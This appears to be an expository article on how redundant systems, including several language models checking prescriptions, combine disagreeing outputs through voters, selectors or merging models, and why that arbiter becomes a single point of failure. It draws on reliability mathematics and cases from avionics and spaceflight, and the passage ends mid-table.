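# Arbitration between disagreeing AI subsystems and the single point of failure it creates

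## Redundant channels and the component that decides between them

In engineering, redundancy means giving a system more parts than the job needs so that it keeps working when one fails. Airliners carry several flight computers, and chemical plants use several sensors for one measurement. Developers now do something similar with AI by putting the same question to several models and combining the answers. In all these systems, some component has to turn several answers into one, and everything the system does passes through that component.

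A pharmacy might use three language models from three developers to check prescriptions before it hands out the drugs. Each model receives the prescription and the patient's age, weight, diagnosis, allergies and other medicines, then approves or rejects the prescription and gives its reasons. A fourth component reads the three replies and issues a single verdict, and the pharmacy's software acts on that verdict alone. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Models A and B approve the prescription, but Model C rejects it because the antibiotic is one of those that strengthen warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. Whether the patient gets the antibiotic then depends on how the fourth component handles the disagreement.

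The pharmacy is invented, but it is close to current practice. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes the pharmacist's check as a critical but heavily burdened final safeguard, and proposes a language-model system to help with it. In Utah, an AI chatbot called Doctronic already renews prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors reviewed every order in the program's first phase, and the chatbot transfers patients to a doctor when a request needs more attention. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot that covers first prescriptions for acne treatments. A physician approves each prescription beforehand in a first stage of 100 patients, and reviews them only afterwards in a second stage of 500.

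A pharmacy might use three models in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five models the same 100 prescriptions, which contained errors including wrong doses, drugs that did not fit the diagnosis, dangerous interactions, duplicated drugs and missing allergy tests. The models missed different errors. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, caught the most drug interactions but the fewest mismatches with the diagnosis.

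### Two ways to lose the benefit

A *channel* is one of several parts that do the same job in parallel. Models A, B and C are channels, and so are three airspeed sensors on one aircraft. The *arbiter* is the component that turns their outputs into one. The pharmacy copies an old arrangement called triple modular redundancy, but uses language models where the older systems use circuits. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* as three modules that perform the same task in parallel while a majority voter picks the output.

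A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Under a majority vote, the arbiter is a single point of failure, but none of the three models is, because the other two can outvote it. If a bug makes the arbiter read "do not approve" as "approve", the patient takes the drug even though all three models correctly rejected it. Flad and colleagues also note that in hardware, the failure of a single voter can bring down the whole system unless designers add self-checking logic or duplicate the voting circuit.

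In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes several channels fail together. If a clerk leaves warfarin off the patient's list of medicines, all three models will probably approve the antibiotic, and the arbiter will pass on their approval as its designers intended. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, call this common-mode failure and describe it as the dominant threat in safety-critical applications, ahead of physical hardware faults.

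A designer can reduce common-cause failures by making the channels less alike, using different developers, training data and sources for the patient's record. This does not protect against a broken arbiter, because even three perfect, independent models still send their answers through it.

### What an arbiter may do

Flad and colleagues complain that engineers in this area describe functionally equivalent methods under different names. *A taxonomy for software voting algorithms used in safety-critical systems*, by Latif-Shabgahi, Bass and Bennett, surveys more than 70 references on voting algorithms alone. For AI systems, it helps to sort arbiters by how much freedom they have over the output.

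A *voter* has the least. It applies a fixed rule and never judges content. For yes-or-no signals the usual rule is the majority, which a circuit computes from inputs $A$, $B$ and $C$ as

$$\text{Out} = AB \lor BC \lor CA,$$

so that the output is "yes" whenever at least two inputs are. In the warfarin case a majority voter approves, and the warning from model C goes no further. (Whether a lone dissenter is more likely to be right than two models that agree is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

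Numbers allow other rules. Suppose that the pharmacy also asks each model for the right dose of a child's liquid medicine, and the answers are 5 ml, 5.2 ml and 50 ml, the last from a slipped decimal point. A middle-value voter outputs 5.2 ml. A plain average gives about 20 ml, roughly four times what either sensible answer recommends. A weighted average can repair this by giving each input $x_i$ a weight $w_i$:

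$$y = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights can come from several places. Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett, in *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems*, list prior estimates of each module's reliability, confidence measures from the sensors themselves, the distances between the inputs, and a record of how often each module has agreed with the others in the past. Their own voter uses distance. For two inputs that differ by $d_{ij}$ it computes an agreement score

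$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + (d_{ij}/a)^q},$$

where $a$ is the distance at which agreement falls to one half and $q$ sets how sharply it falls. The weight of an input is its average agreement with the other inputs. With $a$ = 1 ml and $q$ = 2, the two sensible doses get weights of about 0.48 each and the 50 ml dose gets about 0.0005, so the output is 5.12 ml.

The average is a reasonable dose, but no model proposed it. This hardly matters for a liquid, but drug names can't be averaged. Designers of many safety-critical systems prefer majority or middle-value rules because the output is always something that a channel produced.

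A *selector* has more freedom. It evaluates the candidate outputs and passes one of them on unchanged. In the pharmacy this could be a fourth language model that reads the three replies, finds the point about bleeding convincing, and passes on the rejection from model C. No majority rule can do that. The price is that a selector can also prefer a well-written wrong answer. (Engineers sometimes call the middle-value rule a "mid-value selector". It belongs with the voters all the same, since it looks only at the order of the numbers.)

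A *merging model* writes a new answer from the ones it receives. It might return "approve, with a lower dose of warfarin and a blood test in three days", which none of the three models returned. The new answer could be better than all of its inputs or contain a mistake that none of them contains.

Some arbiters *switch to a fallback* and need not compare parallel answers. Hitt and Mulcare describe a software technique called a recovery block, in which a primary module runs first and an acceptance test examines its output. If the test fails, the system returns to its state before the primary module ran, and an alternate can take over. The acceptance test is a *checker*, which judges whether an output is acceptable but produces no output of its own. A pharmacy built this way would run model A alone, compare its verdict with a table of known interactions, and send the prescription to a human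 pharmacist whenever the two conflict.

Real designs mix voting and standby spares. One aircraft arrangement in Hitt and Mulcare has three active channels feeding a voter and a fourth on standby, which replaces the first active channel to fail.

Giving the arbiter more freedom also makes its behavior harder to predict. A majority voter with three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible input combinations, so an engineer can quickly test them all. A model that merges the subsystems' outputs accepts any text, so nobody can test every possible input.

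### When the channels do not agree

An older classification of voters cuts across the one above. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues separate *type A* voters, which produce an output only if enough inputs agree, from *type B* voters, which always produce one. Majority voting is type A, while the middle value and the weighted average are type B.

With three models and only two possible verdicts, a majority always exists, so the distinction does not arise. If there is a third verdict, such as "approve at a lower dose", the models can split three ways, and a majority voter then has nothing to output. In their experiments, Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues count such a result as "benign", a category separate from correct and incorrect results.

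How much a designer should value a voter that can decline to answer depends on what the designer wants to maximize. Hitt and Mulcare describe voters that can raise an "unsafe" signal when the errors are too large to tell which output is correct, and they define two quantities:

- *Reliability* is the probability that the output is correct and the voter does not raise the signal.
- *Safety* is reliability plus the probability that the voter raises the signal.

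One voter can be safer than another but less reliable. In an invented example, a majority voter gets 970 of 1,000 prescriptions right and 30 wrong, and never declines to answer, so its reliability and safety are both 97%. A stricter voter answers only when all three models agree. It gets 900 right and 5 wrong, and refers the other 95 to a pharmacist, so its reliability is 90% and its safety is 99.5%. The stricter voter is better if a pharmacist is on duty, but may be useless otherwise.

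Selectors and merging models tend towards type B by default, because a language model given three answers and asked for one will usually supply one. A designer who wants the model to decline has to build that option in.

### Masking a fault and detecting it

*Masking* a fault means keeping the output correct despite it. *Detecting* a fault means finding out that something has gone wrong, but not necessarily what the correct output is.

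Two channels are enough to detect an error. If a pharmacy runs only models A and C, and one approves while the other rejects, the software can flag the case for review but cannot tell which model erred. Flad and colleagues give a hardware example, an encryption circuit that contains two copies of one unit and, when they disagree, holds its previous value until they match again. Masking an error takes a third channel. With model B added, the software can follow the majority immediately, without human review.

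Outvoting a faulty channel can also hide its fault. Suppose an update breaks model B, so that it now approves everything. As long as A and C both reject the dangerous prescriptions, the pharmacy's verdicts stay correct and nobody notices the fault. The pharmacy believes it has three working channels but has only two. The next time A wrongly approves something, B agrees with it, and together they outvote C. A fault like this, which stays unnoticed until the system needs the faulty component, is a *latent fault*. Hitt and Mulcare warn that masking a permanent fault leaves a system less able to deal with later faults.

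Avionics designers therefore do both. In the three-channel device that Hitt and Mulcare describe, a voter outputs the middle signal, and comparators then measure how far each channel is from that output. A channel that stays too far away for too long counts as faulty. The pharmacy could do something like this with little effort by recording every two-to-one split and watching for a model that is repeatedly outvoted. The record would also show whether a model is often right when outvoted, if someone later checks the answers.

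### Stopping safely and continuing to run

How an arbiter should handle a disagreement depends on whether the system can safely stop. A *fail-operational* system continues to function after a fault. Flad and colleagues contrast it with fail-silent and fail-stop systems, which stop producing output. Hitt and Mulcare report that automatic landing in civil aircraft typically has to survive any single failure. Fly-by-wire, which moves the control surfaces through electrical signals instead of mechanical links, typically has to survive two, because the aircraft needs it for the whole flight.

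Other functions may fail as long as they do so without endangering the aircraft. Some aircraft move their control surfaces automatically to reduce the strain that gusts put on the structure. The aircraft can fly without this function, but a fault that drove a surface to its limit could damage the structure. Designers therefore make such a function *fail-passive*, meaning that it does nothing when it fails. A *failsafe* function may still do something when it fails, if the effect is mild and slow enough for the crew to handle.

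When its subsystems disagree about a prescription, a pharmacy can usually hold it and call a pharmacist, because a routine refill can wait until the afternoon. But withholding insulin from a patient who needs it tonight is itself dangerous. The same arbiter may therefore need to decline to answer in the first case and answer in the second. No voting rule specifies which to do, so somebody has to decide beforehand for each kind of prescription.

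### Why the arbiter is hard to remove

In a few cases, engineers can avoid the weak point by leaving out the arbiter. Flad and colleagues describe "voter-less" proposals for extremely small circuits, in which redundant wires meet and the correct signals physically overpower the faulty ones. This works because voltages add up, which verdicts on a prescription don't do.

Usually the world outside the system accepts only one output. A patient either receives a pill or does not, and a car's brake can carry out only one command even if three computers each calculate their own. Designers can choose where to merge the channels. Hitt and Mulcare mention voting on the inputs, on the results of the calculation, and at the entrance to the actuator, the device that moves the control surface. A later vote leaves fewer unprotected parts after it, but the channels still have to meet somewhere.

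Showing all three verdicts to the pharmacist also does not help, since the pharmacist then becomes the arbiter. Similarly, in the prescription study, two pharmacists graded the models' answers independently and disagreed on eight of 270 items. Huang and colleagues had them discuss those items and had a senior researcher decide any they could not resolve.

Engineers have long accepted arbiters partly because arbiters were simple. When Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues tested their voters, they assumed that every voter worked correctly, because a voting algorithm is usually simpler than the modules it monitors. A language model that judges or merges the answers of other language models is no simpler than they are, and may be a copy of one of them. When such a model, or a plain vote, turns the outputs of several AI models into a single outcome, does it need its own oversight, and if so, what kind?

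## How reliable a voter must be

In the 1950s and 1960s, mathematicians and engineers worked out how much an unreliable voter reduces a system's reliability. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute correctly when every part of it sometimes errs. He proposed running the same data through three copies of the machine and sending the results to a *majority organ*, which does the same job as the majority voter in the pharmacy. Since the majority organ would also be built from error-prone parts, he gave it an error probability of its own.

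### Three channels and one voter

The calculation is easiest with a perfect voter. Let $R$ be the reliability of one channel, meaning the probability that it does its job correctly, and suppose that the three channels fail independently of one another. The output is right if all three channels work, which has probability $R^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3R^2(1-R)$. Together that makes

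$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3.$$

If each of the pharmacy's three models gets 90% of prescriptions right, and their errors are independent, a perfect majority voter gets 97.2% right. If each model is right 99% of the time, voting reduces errors from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. Voting cuts errors by a larger factor when the models are more reliable, because the vote is wrong only if at least two models fail on the same prescription. If each model is right only half the time, voting changes nothing, and if each is right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

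Now give the voter a reliability $V$, and assume that the output is wrong whenever the voter fails. The system then works with probability $V(3R^2 - 2R^3)$. It beats a single channel only if this is greater than $R$, which means that

$$V > \frac{1}{3R - 2R^2}.$$

| Reliability of one channel | Failures of one channel | Failures of three channels with a perfect voter | Voter reliability needed to break even |
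|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 35.2% | 0.926 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 15.6% | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.926 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.9903 |

The requirement is loosest at $R = 3/4$, where $3R - 2R^2$ reaches its maximum of 9/8. Even there, the voter's reliability must exceed 8/9, or about 0.889. If the voter is less reliable than that, a single channel is more reliable than three channels with the voter, no matter how reliable the channels are.

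A voter that is only as reliable as its channels always makes the system less reliable than a single channel. Setting $V = R$ gives a system reliability of $R(3R^2 - 2R^3)$, which is below $R$ because the bracket is below 1 for any imperfect channel. Every answer passes through the voter, which fails as often as a single channel would, and the system also fails when two channels fail together.

A voter can be well above the break-even reliability and still cause most of the system's failures. With $R = 0.99$ and $V = 0.999$, the system fails in about 0.13% of cases, compared with 1% for a single channel, but the voter causes about three quarters of those failures. To cause no more failures than the channels do, the voter would have to fail in only about 0.03% of cases, over 30 times less often than a single channel.

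Von Neumann's majority organ is slightly more forgiving than this voter. When it malfunctions, it outputs the opposite of the majority, which happens to be correct if the majority was wrong. If the organ errs with probability $\varepsilon$ and each input with probability $\eta$, the output errs with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If each input is wrong 10% of the time, the organ's output is wrong just as often when the organ itself errs 7.6% of the time. This break-even rate is 7.4% for a voter whose failures always make the output wrong. An organ that errs at least a sixth of the time cannot improve on any inputs that are right more than half the time.

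Von Neumann also analyzed long computations that repeat the vote many times. If $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth, the error rate settles at a stable level a little above $\varepsilon$. For example, if organs err 8% of the time, the final error rate is roughly 10%. If $\varepsilon$ is above one sixth, the output gradually becomes no better than a coin toss. Repeated voting cannot bring the error rate below that of the last organ.

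### Three voters instead of one

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied redundancy for space and military computers that nobody could repair during a mission. A typical application needed 95% reliability over about 100 hours, which was roughly a computer's mean time to failure then. If failures occur at a constant rate, a computer has only a 37% chance of lasting that long. Triplicating the whole computer lowers that chance to 31%, even with a perfect voter.

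One proposal is to divide the computer into $m$ modules and triplicate each one. A small module is much more reliable than the whole computer, so voting on its output helps. Each copy of a module also gets its own voter, which reads the outputs of all three copies of the module before it. A broken voter spoils the input to only one copy, and the next voters outvote that copy, so no single voter inside the computer can make it fail.

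In this arrangement, the failure of a voter has the same effect as the failure of the module copy it feeds. Suppose that the computer without redundancy has reliability $R_0$ and that its modules are equally reliable, so that each has reliability $R_0^{1/m}$. A module copy works together with its voter with probability $VR_0^{1/m}$, and all $m$ trios have to work, which gives

$$\left(3V^2R_0^{2/m} - 2V^3R_0^{3/m}\right)^m.$$

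If voters never fail, dividing the computer into more modules always makes it more reliable, and 60 modules are enough for 95% reliability. Real voters do fail, and each further division adds more of them, so the computer's reliability falls to zero as the number of modules $m$ grows without limit. The best number of modules is approximately $\ln R_0 / \ln V$, where $R_0$ is the reliability of the computer without redundancy and $V$ is the reliability of a voter. With that many modules, a module and its voter fail equally often.

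Lyons and Vanderkulk work through an example with $R_0 = 0.37$ and $V = 0.999$, for which the optimum is 1,000 modules. A copy of a module and its voter then each fail about once in 1,000 missions, so the pair fails with probability 0.002. The probability that two of the three pairs in a trio fail is about $3 \times 0.002^2$, or 0.000012. Over 1,000 trios this adds up to a 1.2% chance of failure, so the computer's reliability is 0.988.

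If a part's failure rate grows with its size, this optimum makes the computer six times as large as it would be without redundancy. A module and a voter that fail equally often are then equally large, so voters make up half of the computer. A designer can choose a much smaller computer than that. In the same example, 67 modules give a reliability of 0.95 at 3.2 times the original size, which is only seven more modules than perfect voters would require.

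Adding voters can make a system less reliable. For example, the pulse generator that synchronizes a computer feeds many modules at once. A designer could triplicate the generator and put three voters at the output, or wire the three generators directly to the three copies of each module. Lyons and Vanderkulk show that direct wiring is more reliable whenever a generator is more reliable than a voter.

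### The Saturn launch computer

The computer that guided the Saturn rockets used this design. MSFC's *Astrionics System Handbook* (1968), from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, lists seven triplicated modules, among them the timing circuits, the arithmetic unit and a unit for multiplication and division. Voters compare an average of 13 output signals from each module. (A NASA overview of redundancy in spaceborne computers, NASA's *Redundancy*, puts the average at ten.)

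The handbook also explains why the engineers put votes between the modules instead of simply comparing three complete computers. A fault in each of two computers could spoil that comparison, wherever the faults were, whereas voting between modules lets the system survive a broken arithmetic unit in one channel and a broken timing circuit in another.

According to MSFC, the logic without redundancy had an estimated reliability of 0.955 over 250 hours, so it would fail 4.5% of the time. By the formulas, three complete copies with a perfect voter would fail about 0.6% of the time, and seven equal triplicated modules with perfect voters about 0.09%. NASA describes the real triplicated logic as about twenty times more reliable than a single copy, with about three and a half times the components. That would mean it failed about 0.2% of the time. Imperfect voters and modules of unequal reliability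 probably explain some of the gap between 0.09% and 0.2%, since Lyons and Vanderkulk show that both reduce the gain from redundancy.

Early designers triplicated single logic gates, but NASA reports that as components improved, failure rates made it better to triplicate much larger units, such as whole memories or arithmetic units, so that the voters were simple compared with what they checked. Soldered joints and connector pins had also become a significant source of failures, which was another reason to have fewer connections. *Application of redundancy in the Saturn 5 guidance and control system* describes techniques other than voting at every level of the system, from resistors and relays wired in series or parallel to complete backup subsystems.

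To deal with latent faults, Saturn's engineers also added *disagreement detectors*, circuits that signaled the ground whenever a voter's inputs differed. These were especially important before launch. If one copy of a module has already failed at liftoff, the voter needs both of the others, so the trio's reliability falls to $R^2$, which is lower than the reliability $R$ of a single copy without voting.

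Long missions create the same problem. One channel will probably fail eventually, and then both of the others have to survive. At a constant failure rate, three channels with a voter become less reliable than one channel after about 0.69 of a channel's mean time to failure, when $R$ has dropped to one half. NASA describes a remedy, which is to switch off both the failed channel and one of the two good ones after the first failure. This helps because a voter can't tell which of two disagreeing channels is right, and one channel is more likely to last than two. When $R$ is one half, a single channel and an ordinary voted trio each have a 50% chance of still working, while a trio that drops to one channel has a chance of about 69%, provided that the switch works.

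### The last voter

Triplicating the voters works only when another triplicated module follows them. If the rocket swivels its engine with one actuator that accepts one command, a single voter must combine the outputs of the last three voters. The whole system cannot be more reliable than that single voter.

Von Neumann had a second scheme that postpones this step. It carries each signal on a bundle of many lines and treats the signal as "yes" if nearly all the lines carry a pulse and as "no" if almost none do. Several broken organs cannot change the signal a large bundle carries. But something still has to read the bundle at the end of the computation and act on it.

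Engineers can avoid a final voter by keeping the channels separate until they reach the load. Each channel drives its own actuator, and all of the actuators push on the same part. If one of three pushes the wrong way, the other two overpower it, which has the same effect as a majority vote. Healthy actuators never move exactly alike, so engineers have to synchronize them to keep them from straining against each other. A failed actuator must also stop resisting so that the others can move it. The shared part remains a single point of failure, but engineers can make a steel joint much stronger than it needs to be.

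Another option is to build the vote into the actuator. Kalange, Smith and Martin (1967), in *Redundancy employing majority voting for a Saturn servoactuator*, describe such an actuator, designed to keep the steering of the Saturn's third stage working after single-point failures. Their reasons for choosing majority voting include its simplicity and its low weight, size and power consumption.

A *self-checking voter* is built so that its failures can be detected. In a simple version, two voters read the same three channels, and a comparator passes on their result only if they agree. Suppose each voter fails once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other. Both fail together once in a million cases, but they disagree and give no output about once in 500, twice as often as one voter alone would fail. Like the stricter voter in the pharmacy, the pair gives fewer wrong outputs but more missing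 ones, so an aircraft about to land would need a second pair to take over.

Every output also passes through the comparator, or through the switch in designs where a checker hands control to a fallback. But the comparator only has to check whether two signals are equal, so engineers can make it simpler than the voters and test it more thoroughly.

### When the arbiter is an AI model

All of these calculations assume that the channels fail independently, which may well be untrue of language models with similar training. They also assume that the voters fail independently of the channels and of one another. Triplicated voters are useful because random wear breaks one circuit and leaves its two copies intact. Three copies of one language model that read the same three answers will often make the same mistake, so triplicating an AI arbiter this way achieves much less. An arbiter that is a copy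 of model A may also side with A when A is wrong and the other two models are right.

A failed selector does not always make the output wrong. If all three models return the same verdict, the selector can only pass it on. Its choice matters only when the models disagree, and it may then pick a correct minority verdict.

A different formula allows for this. Let $a_2$ be the probability that the selector picks the right verdict when two of the three channels are right, and let $a_1$ be the same probability when only one is. For yes-or-no verdicts and independent channels, the reliability of the system is

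$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R)\,a_2 + 3R(1-R)^2\,a_1.$$

At $R = 0.9$ this comes to $0.729 + 0.243\,a_2 + 0.027\,a_1$. A selector that picks one of the three answers at random has $a_2 = 2/3$ and $a_1 = 1/3$, which gives exactly 0.9, the reliability of a single channel. So a selector only has to beat chance on both kinds of split to improve on one channel. That is much easier than reaching the 0.926 reliability required of a voter whose failures always spoil the output.

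It is harder to beat a working majority voter, which costs almost nothing to run. The selector has to rescue more lone correct answers than it loses by overruling correct majorities, and this requires

$$a_1 > \frac{R}{1-R}\,(1-a_2).$$

At $R = 0.9$, splits in which the majority is right are nine times as common as splits in which it is wrong. If the selector overrules 5% of the correct majorities, it has to choose 45% of the lone correct answers to match majority voting. At $R = 0.99$ the ratio is 99 to 1, and a selector that overrules 2% of the correct majorities does worse than majority voting even if it chooses every lone correct answer.

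If the selector is as accurate on splits as the channels are in general, so that $a_1 = a_2 = R$, the formula reduces to $3R^2 - 2R^3$, the same as for a perfect majority voter. A fourth model of the same quality as the other three, with errors independent of theirs, therefore does no better as a selector than a circuit that counts votes. In practice it may do worse, because models are likely to disagree on the harder cases, where the selector will probably be less accurate too.

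Merging models can also introduce a mistake when all three inputs are correct. At $R = 0.9$, all three channels are right in 73% of cases. A merging model that got one in ten of those cases wrong would cancel the entire gain from 90% to 97.2%. It could recover some of that gain by answering correctly when most or all of its inputs are wrong, but such cases are rare at this reliability.

An AI arbiter is also hard to test, because a model that disagrees with the other two is rarely right. If three independent models are each right 90% of the time, a test set of 1,000 prescriptions will contain about 243 splits in which the majority is right and only about 27 in which the minority is right. The pharmacy would have to judge from those 27 cases whether its arbiter can recognize a correct minority.

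## What counts as disagreement and which rule settles it

The calculations so far assume that two channels either agree or disagree. That works for yes-or-no verdicts, but healthy sensors rarely give identical readings because they sit in different places, pick up different noise and measure at slightly different moments. An arbiter that reads sensors therefore needs a rule for how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

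### How far apart healthy channels can be

Suppose the pharmacy keeps insulin in a refrigerator with three thermometers, each accurate to within 0.5 °C when it works. They read 4.6, 5.0 and 5.3 °C, so a middle-value voter outputs 5.0 °C, and it still does if the third thermometer breaks and reads 19 °C. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, explains why one fault can't do much harm to this kind of voter. The middle value either comes from a working thermometer or lies between the readings of two working ones, so it is acceptable in both cases.

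To find out which thermometer to replace, the arbiter also needs a *tolerance threshold*. Two healthy thermometers can differ by as much as 1 °C if one reads half a degree too high and the other half a degree too low. In general, if a healthy sensor always reads within $\delta$ of the truth, only a difference of more than $2\delta$ proves that at least one of the two sensors is faulty. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) uses the same rule for avionics sensors.

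This rule misses some faults, and no better rule exists. Suppose three thermometers are each permitted an error of 0.5 °C, and two read 5.5 °C while the third reads 6.5 °C. If the true temperature is 6 °C, all three are working correctly. If it is 5 °C, the third is faulty because its error is 1.5 °C. No voter can distinguish these cases, because the readings are the same in both.

Real noise has no firm limit, so any threshold will sometimes reject a good channel and sometimes accept a bad one. Suppose the noise in each thermometer follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and a fault makes one thermometer read 1 °C too high. The arbiter compares it with a healthy one:

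| Threshold | Two healthy thermometers exceed it | A faulty and a healthy one stay within it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 °C | 16% of readings | 2% of readings |
| 0.6 °C | 3.4% | 8% |
| 0.85 °C | 0.3% | 30% |
| 1.0 °C | 0.04% | 50% |

A *persistence time* reduces both errors by making the arbiter wait until a difference has lasted. With one reading a minute and a threshold of 0.6 °C, two healthy thermometers differ by more than the threshold about 49 times a day, but three times in a row only about once every 18 days. The faulty thermometer has a 78% chance of exceeding the threshold three times in a row in its first three minutes. These figures assume that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next, which isn't true if, for example, someone leaves the door open and warms the nearest thermometer for five minutes.

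This adds a delay, but Butler reports that even a few minutes' delay barely affects the reliability of a typical voted system. The voter masks the fault during the delay, so the main danger is that a second channel fails before it ends.

Space Shuttle engineers found thresholds very hard to set. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, they generally allowed a reading to be three standard deviations from normal, and two readings to differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times that amount. (For the thermometers, this gives 0.85 °C.) But they often lacked the test data to measure the standard deviation, so they calculated it. In some cases the shuttle could not fly safely with errors that large, so they tightened the threshold and accepted more false alarms.

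The shuttle's rate gyros, which measure rotation, caused a different problem. The shuttle hardly turned in orbit, so working gyros read close to zero, and a gyro stuck at zero looked normal. If two gyros were stuck when the shuttle began to turn, the arbiter could reject the two that worked. The first fix prevented this but made the system switch between gyros so often that the thrusters burned much more fuel. The final fix was far more complex than the original design.

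Thresholds also depend on how the aircraft is flying. If two healthy computers sample a signal 40 milliseconds apart, and the signal can change by 10 degrees a second, their readings can differ by 0.4 degrees. When the aircraft changes mode, the output may jump, and a computer that switches a moment early looks faulty. Butler prefers to synchronize identical computers and give them identical inputs, so that healthy outputs match exactly and the arbiter needs no threshold. Designers can't do this with separate sensors, or with AI models from different developers.

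### Correct programs that disagree

It doesn't work for different programs either. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program independently, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results from such versions if they compare numbers of limited precision, even if every version is correct.

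Suppose three programs calculate a patient's kidney function from a blood test and halve a 100 mg dose if the result is below 30. The programs have no bugs, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and so round differently. One gets 29.9999 and outputs 50 mg, while the other two get 30.0001 and output 100 mg.

To accept both doses as equal, the arbiter would need a tolerance of 50 mg, which would hide real errors of the same size. The programs could treat anything above 29.99 as 30, but then two of their results could fall on either side of 29.99. If they round to whole numbers first, the boundary moves to 29.5. Any rule that sorts a continuous quantity into categories has a boundary, and two almost equal numbers can fall on either side of it.

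The programs can avoid the split by all comparing the same kidney function value, such as the middle one of their results, with 30. Choosing that value adds another arbiter partway through the calculation. It also forces every team to build its program around the same intermediate quantity, which makes the versions less independent.

The same thing can happen when AI models convert probability estimates into yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose three models put the chance of a dangerous interaction at 49%, 51% and 52%, and each rejects the prescription if its estimate is above 50%. The vote is two to one, although the estimates are almost the same. Estimates of 5%, 51% and 52% produce the same vote, so a voter that receives only the verdicts cannot distinguish near-agreement from serious dispute.

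### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured.

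The flight computers had acted on a false *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the computers lower the nose when they detect a high value. The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each with its own data unit. One unit had begun to send short bursts of wrong values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally.

For most measurements the computers used the middle of three values. They treated angle of attack differently because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two sensors on the right can be wrong together and outvote the one on the left. The computers therefore processed the data as follows:

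1. They compared the three values 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. To calculate commands, they normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast this average could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the middle value, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
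4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average for one sample, without limiting its change or first checking it against the middle value.

This procedure handled a single spike well, because the spike had ended by step 4, and a lasting error, because the unit was rejected after one second. It failed if a second spike was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The first spike started the waiting period but was too short for the unit to be rejected, and the second arrived when the computers weren't checking. Sensor 1 then gave 50.6° and sensor 2 gave 2.3°, so the computers used an average of about 26°. They moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft, 10° towards nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch, and the aircraft lost 690 feet.

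A plain middle-value voter would have output about 2.3°, since the other two units were working. Airbus had first used a simpler algorithm from the A320. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent this, and the redesign introduced the flaw. The engineers considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the new algorithm could handle them. Their reviews, simulations and tests did not reveal the problem.

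Having several computers did not help. Each had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification. Small timing differences between the channels triggered fault messages, and control passed to another computer. That computer used the same algorithm, and the nose dropped again less than three minutes after the first drop.

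The faulty data unit was also to blame, and seat belts would have prevented many of the injuries. The ATSB reported that the algorithm was generally very effective and that this was its only known failure of the kind in over 28 million flight hours. Still, Airbus had installed three units so that the aircraft could tolerate a fault in one.

Airbus later removed the 1.2-second waiting period. It kept the average of sensors 1 and 2 but, according to the ATSB, added more consistency checks and a test that rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings oscillate.

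The voter that AP and colleagues designed also holds an old value when its chosen sensor goes wrong, but it checks every new reading before using it. If the sensor is bad for too many cycles in a row, the voter switches to another. The designers proved in the proof assistant Rocq that their code always follows these rules, but the proof assumes that only a limited number of sensors go wrong at once. It gives no guarantee if two sensors freeze at similar values and outvote a working third, as happened to an Airbus near Perpignan the following month.

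### How many votes it takes to act

A majority is only one possible requirement. Safety engineers describe an arbiter as *k-out-of-n* if it acts when at least $k$ of its $n$ channels call for action. In the pharmacy, the action is to reject a prescription.

The choice of $k$ trades missed hazards against false alarms. Suppose each channel misses a hazard with probability $m$ and raises a false alarm with probability $f$, independently of the others. A one-out-of-two arbiter misses a hazard only if both channels do, with probability $m^2$, but gives a false alarm if either channel does, with probability $2f - f^2$. For two-out-of-two these become $2m - m^2$ and $f^2$. For two-out-of-three they are $3m^2 - 2m^3$ and $3f^2 - 2f^3$. If each model misses 10% of dangerous prescriptions and rejects 5% of safe ones, the results are:

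| Rule | Dangerous prescriptions missed | Safe prescriptions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 5% |
| One-out-of-two | 1% | 9.75% |
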